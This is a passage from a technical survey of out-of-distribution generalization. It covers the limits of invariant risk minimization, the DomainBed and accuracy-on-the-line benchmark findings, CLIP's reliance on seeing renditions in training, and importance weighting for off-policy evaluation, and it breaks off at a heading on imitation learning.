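Suppose $f$ and the representation are both linear, with $m$ training environments and $d_s$ spurious dimensions. Under mild conditions, when $m > d_s$ the IRM solution is the invariant predictor, which makes the best use of the core features and ignores the spurious ones. When $m \le d_s$, some representation that includes spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower error, so the invariant predictor is no longer the IRM solution.

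Two countries and two spurious features are enough to see why. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let the greenness and the brightness of the background each have variance 1. In one country greenness averages $2y$ and brightness averages $y$, while in the other the averages are $y$ and $2y$. Each feature alone has a different relation to the label in each country. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both, so the same final layer is optimal for it in both. Suppose the core feature has mean $y$ and variance 1. We calculate these accuracies, including for a third country where both background relations are reversed:

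| Features used | Both training countries | Reversed country |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the two spurious features | 98% | 2% |
| Core feature and sum | 99% | 7% |

All three rows satisfy IRM's constraint on the training countries, and the last has the lowest error.

In the general proof, such a combination comes from solving a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the $d_s$ weights of the combination and the final-layer weight that all environments must share, so there are $d_s + 1$ of them. Each environment adds one equation, so with $d_s$ environments or fewer, a combination that uses the spurious features always exists. With $d_s + 1$ environments, usually only the zero combination is left. For example, a third training country where greenness and brightness both average $2y$ would rule out their sum, because its mean there is $4y$.

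For ten core and ten spurious dimensions, this threshold requires 11 environments, slightly fewer than in the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, though the two results assume different models. The threshold also does not grow with the number of pixels. More importantly, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this many environments are necessary, whereas the earlier theorem showed only that a certain number is enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real images to have far more spurious dimensions than anyone has environments.

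### A predictor that changes outside the training data

With a nonlinear representation, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on almost all the training data and badly elsewhere. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, each with variance 1, nearly every example lies about 32 units from the mean of its class and environment, so balls of radius 39 around these means contain almost all the training data. The representation keeps only the core features inside the balls but keeps every feature outside them, where the final layer uses the spurious features exactly as ERM would.

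By their bound, fewer than 3 in 100 trillion training examples fall outside the balls, and the penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction. No one could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one using a realistic sample. The few examples outside may even make it look better, since ERM has lower error on them. But in a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious relations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. Similar arguments apply to V-REx and other alternatives.

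The theorem shows that the penalized objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent finds it. The construction needs regions that the training data leave almost empty. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole space, ERM or worst-case training could be expected to do as well as IRM. Colored MNIST is a counterexample to the broad form of that claim. Both colors occur with every digit in training, so the test environment contains no new kind of image, yet IRM reached 67% accuracy there and ERM only 17%.

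### A zero penalty without invariance

IRMv1 has a further weakness even when the environments overlap completely. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The target $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A core bit $x_1$ has the wrong sign 10% of the time in every environment. A spurious bit $x_2$ has the wrong sign with probability $\beta$, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. Exact IRM outputs the expected target given $x_1$, which is $0.8x_1$.

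IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error. With squared error, its penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - y)\,\Phi] = 0$ in each environment. Let $a$ be the output when both bits are $+1$ and $b$ the output when $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$, with opposite outputs for opposite inputs. The condition becomes

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

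The two training environments give two equations with four solutions. Two of these, $(0, 0)$ and the invariant $(0.8, 0.8)$, are expected. The other two, about $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$, depend on $x_2$.

The predictor $(0.96, 0.29)$ is not invariant. When $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$, it outputs 0.29, but the expected target is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. Its output is too low in this case and slightly too high when the bits agree. These errors cancel in the average, so the penalty is zero. Since this predictor also has the lowest training loss of the four, IRMv1 with a very large multiplier selects it. The table gives the expected loss, which is half the squared error.

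| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large multiplier | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ wrong 20% of the time (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| $x_2$ wrong 25% of the time (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| $x_2$ wrong 90% of the time (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

As the penalty multiplier increases, the solution moves steadily from the ERM column to the IRMv1 column and relies more on $x_2$. Adding environments of the same kind does not remove the extra solutions, because the condition is linear in $\beta$ and outputs that satisfy it at two values of $\beta$ satisfy it at all of them. The invariant predictor is selected only if the average $\beta$ in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

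In this example only the predictors' confidence suffers, because all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow the sign of $x_1$. The extra solutions also exist only when the core feature is wrong less than 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, so they do not exist there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on colored digits with the 10% setting, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse. Its disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed digit and color separately.

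Sampling noise causes the opposite error, in which the constraint rejects the invariant predictor. With three environments in which $x_1$ is wrong 25% of the time and $x_2$ is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, exact IRM and its linear version both find the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed these percentages by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the linear constraint exactly. A moderate multiplier on the penalty tolerates such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

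Exact invariance does not guarantee the lowest OOD risk either. In another of their examples, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the expected target given either one alone is 0.3 times its value in every environment. The target's relation to the two features together changes across environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. A feature is uninformative when it is 0. If one feature is rarely 0 in training, IRM selects it, even though it may almost always be 0 in other environments. A predictor using the other feature would have the same loss in every environment.

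### Giving each environment its own features

IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, so a network can satisfy the constraint by using features whose values do not overlap between environments. Suppose 90% of the photographs from one country show cows, compared with 10% from another, and the color cast of each country's cameras reveals where a photograph was taken. A representation that contains only the country predicts the animal with 90% accuracy. The same final layer is optimal in both countries because they have no feature values in common. If the animals are blurred and shape predicts them correctly only 75% of the time, IRM favors a representation based on country over one based on shape.

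In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a version of Colored MNIST with this weakness. Label 1 makes up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second. Images with label 0 are mostly red in both, while images with label 1 are mostly green in the first and blue in the second. Each image has its usual color with probability $\rho$. Color therefore helps identify both the environment and the label. In the test environment, the labels are balanced and most images with label 1 are red. The table gives test accuracy.

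| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with feature matching within each label | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| IRM-style training with inferred environments | 43.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% |
| Training on grayscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM remained better than ERM but fell to the level of guessing. Balancing the labels within each environment did not help. Matching the representation's distribution across environments helped somewhat, because a representation that consists of the environment's identity cannot have the same distribution in both. Matching without the IRM penalty gave only 26% to 30% accuracy, and at $\rho = 0.9$ adding matching to IRM was no better than IRM alone. Guo and colleagues attribute IRM's success on the original Colored MNIST to the similarity of its two training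 environments, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Conditions for success

These failures leave open whether IRM is right when its constraint holds exactly and the environments are good enough. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that it can be, without assuming linear relations or Gaussian data. They divide the input into a core part and the rest. Their environments of interest are all distributions that share one fixed relation between the core part and the target. The exact solution then minimizes the OOD risk under these main conditions:

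- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments of interest.
- The training environments together cover all values of the core part.
- The representation has more dimensions than the core part.
- For classification, the core part never settles the label completely.

The proof has two steps. First, if a representation depends on anything besides the core part, one can construct two environments where that other information is related to the target in opposite ways, so the representation is not invariant. Second, no predictor can do better in the worst case than the best predictor that uses only the core part, because in some environments the rest of the input is pure noise.

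The first condition is the main difficulty. It assumes away the accidental combinations that Rosenfeld and colleagues exploit. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody yet knows what would guarantee it in their general setting. Their theorem also does not cover IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for exact IRM when inputs and targets take finitely many values. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters, almost any two distinct environments reveal all the invariances of the family, but if the functions are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

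Lu and colleagues avoid the penalty. Their method, iCaRL, first uses a generative model to recover the hidden variables behind the observations, then tests these variables in pairs to find the causes of the target. Two causes become more dependent on each other once the target is known, which distinguishes them from its effects. Finally, iCaRL trains an ordinary predictor on the causes. With unlimited data, this predictor achieves the best possible OOD risk if the observations depend on the hidden variables in the same way in every environment and if those variables, given the target and the environment, follow a distribution from a broad exponential family.

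The guarantee also requires enough distinct combinations of label and environment. If each hidden variable contributes two statistics to that distribution, the fewest the theorem allows, ten hidden variables require at least 21 combinations. Lu and colleagues used ten hidden variables on Colored MNIST, which has two labels and two training environments, and so only four combinations. That is too few for the theorem to explain iCaRL's test accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 62.8% for IRM and 71.4% for training on grayscale images. On simulated data with a nonlinear mixture, iCaRL had a test error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. Its training error was only 0.29, so it too was far from invariant.

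### Three kinds of shortcut in text

The most favorable recent evidence for the penalty comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, which tested IRMv1 on text. It used a fixed language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore differed only in their objective. The researchers created spurious features in three ways:

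- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test environment.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced the label and also determined the inserted word, through a copy that was wrong 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
- **Selection:** they inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% and 90% of the training texts and in none of the test texts.

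The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, identify the topic of a news article, and classify a plot description as thriller or romance. Each cell gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRMv1.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
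| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 was better in all nine cases but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. It helped even when the shortcut's strength differed only slightly between the environments, and helped more as the difference grew. With no difference, it behaved like ERM.

Two further tests used less artificial features. In biographies labeled by profession, the person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other and none of the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, the penalty raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still below chance. The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman's in positive ones and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy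 from 57% to 67% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on reviews without an inserted name.

Two environments were probably enough because each experiment had one main shortcut, or roughly one spurious dimension as Rosenfeld and colleagues count them. The fixed encoder also gave the model few ways to satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut. The study does not show whether the gains would persist if the whole language model were trained.

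### Where environment labels come from

In these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments to expose it. Environments that come with the data may not expose it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites 2021 work by Dranker, He and Belinkov that tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM had limited benefits when the environments were genres of writing, and did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

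The relation between the core features and the label must also stay the same across environments, and label shift can change it. Even a core feature then predicts the label differently in each environment, as in the spam example, and the penalty discourages the network from using it. The text study kept the classes balanced for this reason. Before using a penalty, one can also check how well a classifier identifies the environment from the input. If it is nearly always right and the label proportions differ between environments, the network can use the environment's identity as a feature, as it did with the green and blue digits.

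When nobody recorded the environment labels, a method can infer them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method in the table above, assigns examples to environments to maximize the IRM objective, then trains using that assignment. It did worse than IRM with the true environment labels at every strength of the color correlation, although this result comes from a single artificial dataset.

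Constructing the labels requires knowing the spurious attribute of each training example, such as gender in the biographies. But anyone with that information already has the group labels that Group DRO needs, and could also reweight the examples directly. The text study did not compare IRMv1 with either method.

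## What out-of-distribution benchmarks show

In domain generalization, a model is trained on several environments, called domains in this literature, and then makes predictions in a domain not seen in training. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for this task, but their results were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, which runs every algorithm under the same conditions.

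### DomainBed

The first release compared nine algorithms. Earlier sections covered three of them: ERM, IRM and Group DRO, which here treats each domain as a group. Four others (DANN, class-conditional DANN, CORAL and MMD) match the distribution of features across domains. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG updates the network on some training domains so that its loss should also fall on others.

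The seven datasets are all for image classification. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. The domains in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet differ in image style, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita uses four of the camera-trap locations of Beery and colleagues. Each domain serves once as the test domain while the algorithm trains on the rest. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

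They chose among the 20 resulting models in three ways:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains with each training domain left out in turn, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark method, because a real user would not have those images.

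The table gives OOD accuracy in percent. The first three columns average over all seven datasets.

| Selection method | ERM | IRM | Best algorithm | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

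No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection method. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They credit this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and add that some competing methods might improve with the same techniques. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), discussing a later version with 14 algorithms, attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

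IRM's small lead under oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7% by our calculation. This is roughly what we would expect from IRM's theory, because most of these datasets have only three training domains and real images probably have many more than three spurious dimensions.

### Choosing a model without test data

Colored MNIST also shows how model selection can favor a spurious feature. On held-out images from the two training domains, a model that relies on color is right 85% of the time, while one that relies on shape is right at most 75% of the time. Training-domain validation therefore selects the color model, which scores 10% on the test domain.

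Leaving out one training domain at a time does not help. A color model trained on the first domain scores 90% on the second, and one trained on the second scores 80% on the first, which again averages 85%. So even if an algorithm produces the right model with some settings, both methods discard it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Like the training objective, this rule needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Training-domain validation assumes the test domain is similar to the training domains, while leave-one-domain-out assumes all the domains come from one common distribution of domains. Training-domain validation did better in their experiments, but we calculate that Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the difference for ERM.

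Information about the test domain can also enter a comparison before training starts, because most of the networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy (67.9%) than training the whole network (65.5%). On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

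High accuracy on a photographic test domain may therefore reflect what the network learned from ImageNet more than what it learned from the training domains. When Yu and colleagues started instead from MoCo-v2 weights, which are learned from unlabeled images, training the whole network gave higher accuracy on Office-Home as well, 57.3% against 43.4%. They recommend comparing algorithms using such weights or no pretrained weights, and found that the ranking of ten algorithms changed under their protocol. They also recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because it is harder to tune the same settings to all of them at once.

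### Accuracy on the line

If specialized methods do not help, perhaps ordinary progress does. In 2021 Miller and colleagues compared the in-distribution and OOD accuracy of many models and found that the two rise together, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The relation is close to a straight line once both accuracies pass through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This function turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Formally, there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

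$$\left| \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)) \right| \le \epsilon$$

If $a = 2$ and models fall exactly on the line, a model with 84% accuracy in distribution has 69% out of distribution, and one with 97.7% has 84%. When $a$ is positive, the model that is more accurate in distribution is also more accurate out of distribution.

Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If a feature raises accuracy in distribution and lowers it elsewhere, the models that rely on it most should have the highest in-distribution accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy, so the line should slope downward. But this inference holds only if relying on the feature lowers accuracy on the test data.

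In the blurred-animal example from the section on dataset shift, the background is right 90% of the time in training and apparent shape is right 80% of the time everywhere. If the background is right 85% of the time in the test country, a model that follows the background still beats one that follows shape. The benchmark then shows accuracy on the line and rewards using the background. The shape model does better only when the background is right less than 80% of the time in the test country.

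Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlations must either reverse out of distribution or become weak enough relative to the noise. The animal example meets this condition, without the correlation reversing, in a country where the background indicates the right animal 60% of the time. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, so a benchmark where out-of-distribution accuracy rises closely with in-distribution accuracy is misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious correlations. The absence of this pattern is weaker evidence that a benchmark is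 well specified, since it can have other causes.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an audit of leading OOD datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital. Most of the audited datasets still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. Several standard test sets clearly fail the audit, with correlations between in-distribution and OOD accuracy of 0.81 on the PACS sketches, 0.89 on one location in Terra Incognita, 0.98 on the online comments of CivilComments and 0.99 on tissue images from one of the hospitals in Camelyon17.

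In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients. Testing it at a second hospital reveals this failure only if tubes are a worse guide to the diagnosis there. To design better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change these correlations.

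This affects how to interpret ERM's success on DomainBed. If the background still helps prediction in all the environments of interest, it is not spurious in the stability sense, and using it is appropriate. But ERM's success there is weak evidence about how it would perform in environments where the background misleads. It also doesn't imply that invariance methods would do better in those environments. On Colored MNIST, where the correlation does reverse, IRM clearly beat ERM only when the test domain was used to choose IRM's settings.

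### Subsets where the line reverses

An average over a whole test set can also hide a failure on part of it. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. On 700 ordinary test images they score 70%, 75% and 80%, and on 300 unusual ones they score 60%, 50% and 40%. Their overall OOD accuracies are 67%, 67.5% and 68%. Overall OOD accuracy therefore rises with in-distribution accuracy, even though the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy does worst on the unusual images.

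Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets. They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. For a chosen subset size, OODSelect looks for the examples that minimize the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum near the chosen size. They computed the final correlation on models that were not used in the search.

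| Test set | Full size | Correlation, full set | Selected subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 30,000 (23%) | −0.90 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | about 300 (8%) | −0.33 |

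The chest X-ray correlation stays negative for subsets of up to 55,000 images, or 77% of the test set, although the paper gives its value at that size as both −0.60 and −0.46. With −0.3 as the threshold for a negative correlation, the largest such subset was 41% of the images from another Camelyon17 hospital and 30% of the VLCS test set. On PACS the effect is small and soon disappears as the subset grows.

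Several checks suggest that the negative correlation was not a chance result of searching many thousands of examples. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. Searches for subsets of different sizes selected many of the same examples. The correlation was also negative when the search and the final test used different families of network, though its strength changed.

The choice of statistic matters more than Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report that their conclusions do not change with rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few outlying models. This is true for the chest X-rays but not for 1,000 images from the second Camelyon17 hospital, where the ordinary correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is 0.35. A few unusual models may therefore account for the reversal there.

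It is also uncertain whether spurious features cause all of these reversals. Wrong test labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. In a control using small sets of examples that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero. This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it does not fully rule out wrong labels, because almost every model fails on the hardest examples and accuracy on them varies too little to show much correlation.

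The best evidence for a shared cause comes from datasets where people can see what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while those left out tended to resemble the training data, with centered bobcats in daylight. In the chest X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Automatic descriptions of the other image sets were unreliable, and for tissue slides even a person may not be able to name the relevant feature.

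In language research, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the assumption that OOD scores reflect failures in real use. It compares the scores of question-answering models with specific shortcuts already documented in such models.

### Noisy labels can reverse the line

The correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can also be negative over a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models that did better in distribution did worse out of distribution.

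They found the same with more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels correlated with the region of the world. The line sloped downward when half the labels were noisy and the networks fit them all. It sloped upward when the labels were clean and, less clearly, when early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks prevented a perfect fit to the noisy labels. A spurious correlation alone therefore did not reverse the slope in these experiments.

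Their explanation is that to fit a wrong label, a model has to use some detail that sets that example apart, so it gives small weights to many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, and no example has a score above 5. In distribution, if these features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their contributions mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 1. But a shift that moves each feature by one unit against its weight lowers every example's score by 10. The classifier then labels every example as negative, so it is wrong on all the positive examples it used to get right.

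The general theorem concerns an example that the classifier correctly labels as positive, and a random shift that affects only the nuisance features. The probability that the shift makes the prediction wrong is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of nuisance features in use, $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, and $C$ is the highest score of any example. The average shift opposes the weights with strength $\gamma$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies. The bound requires $C \le \tau\gamma k$, which means the average shift is large enough to cancel any positive score. In the example, $\sigma = 1$ gives $\Gamma = 12.5$, and the prediction for a positive example is almost certain to be wrong.

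More data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and fitting them takes more nuisance features. In simulations with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The theorem, however, assumes that the shift opposes the learned weights. Resisting label noise may not be enough to do well. *Understanding Domain Generalization* found that several specialized algorithms resist it, but found no clear evidence that this improves their performance in general.

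### Web-scale training

Models trained on images from across the web seem to avoid many of these difficulties. CLIP, the family of image-text models that lost accuracy on animals against unusual backgrounds, does far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. It can also classify a dataset's images without being trained specifically on that dataset. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models this way, accuracy on the OODSelect subsets rose with in-distribution accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models were never trained specifically on the in-distribution data. Both sets may be new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

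Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much of CLIP's success depends on having seen the test domain. They removed near-duplicates from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, which left about 200 million images. They labeled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions such as drawings and paintings, or ambiguous. Using a classifier trained on these labels, they identified 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and 16 million that were almost certainly renditions. At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

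They trained CLIP from scratch on the natural images alone and on other training sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
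| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. Much of its apparent out-of-distribution generalization was therefore in-distribution performance on a very broad training set. Removing only the images that closely resembled test images, as an earlier study did, would not have revealed this because about 11 million other renditions remained in the training set.

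Older benchmarks can lose their value in the same way. Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* that most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, a popular robustness test, are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web images. Those images include plenty of blur and compression artifacts.

Training on more images did not close the gap within the range that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested. From 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate on renditions as models trained on random samples of the same size. They expect the same at larger scales and for other architectures, but their main experiments used one size of CLIP. They also varied image style rather than the correlation between a particular feature and the label, so the results do not directly measure reliance on spurious features.

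Natural images were still somewhat useful, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding some sketches to the training data improved sketch recognition much more than adding photographs did.

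## Shift caused by the agent's own actions

An agent's actions affect which states it meets next, so its data change with its policy, whereas a classifier's predictions have no effect on which photograph it receives next. In the five-cell corridor, a robot that starts in cell 3 and always goes right never visits cells 1 and 2, so a model trained on its data has no examples from those cells, which a randomly moving robot visits.

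### Weighting whole trajectories

Suppose a company has records of decisions made under one policy, $\mu$, and wants to estimate the reward of another policy, $\pi$, without trying it out. Importance weighting works here much as it does for single predictions. The weight of a trajectory is its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$. The probabilities of the starting state and of the transitions are the same under both policies, so they cancel and leave a product of action-probability ratios:

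$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Averaging the recorded rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate, as long as $\mu$ sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ might take. The company does not need to know how the environment works.

The difficulty is variance. Suppose $\mu$ chose uniformly between two actions, while $\pi$ picks one of them 90% of the time. At each step the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The two values are equally common in the records, so the ratio has a mean of 1 and a mean square of (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. Over ten steps the mean squares multiply to $1.64^{10} \approx 141$, so 1,000 recorded trajectories provide only about as much information as 7 trajectories from $\pi$ itself. Over 20 steps the mean square is almost 20,000, and 1,000 recorded trajectories provide less information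 than one from $\pi$.

Very few trajectories carry most of the weight. A ten-step trajectory that always takes the preferred action has a weight of 357, while one that takes it in only five steps has a weight of 0.006. Trajectories that always take the preferred action would make up about 35% of those generated by $\pi$, but they are only one in 1,024 of those recorded.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the product by weighting states instead of trajectories. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the weight on a single step is

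$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

This weight contains only one action ratio, however long the trajectory is. In their example, the states form a circle, and $\mu$ usually moves clockwise while $\pi$ usually moves counterclockwise with the same probability. Each policy spends the same amount of time in every state, so the first factor is always 1. If the probability is 0.9, we calculate that the mean squared weight is about 8 per step, whereas the product of the action ratios over ten steps has a mean square of more than a billion.

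The state ratio is usually unknown, because it depends on the transitions. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it using the fact that, in the long run, the time $\pi$ spends in a state must match how often it arrives there from other states. They adjust the estimated ratio until the recorded transitions satisfy this balance condition. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) instead estimates the state distribution under $\pi$ one time step after another.

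State weights can give a higher variance than trajectory weights, even when the ratios are known exactly. In a two-step example from *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019), the estimate has a variance of 0.32 with state weights and 0.23 with trajectory weights. State weights reduce the variance of each step's term, but they also change how the terms correlate, which can raise the variance of the sum. State weights have a clearer advantage on long trajectories. Under mild conditions, the variance with trajectory weights grows exponentially with the number of steps, while under further conditions the variance with state weights grows only quadratically.

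### Compounding error in imitation

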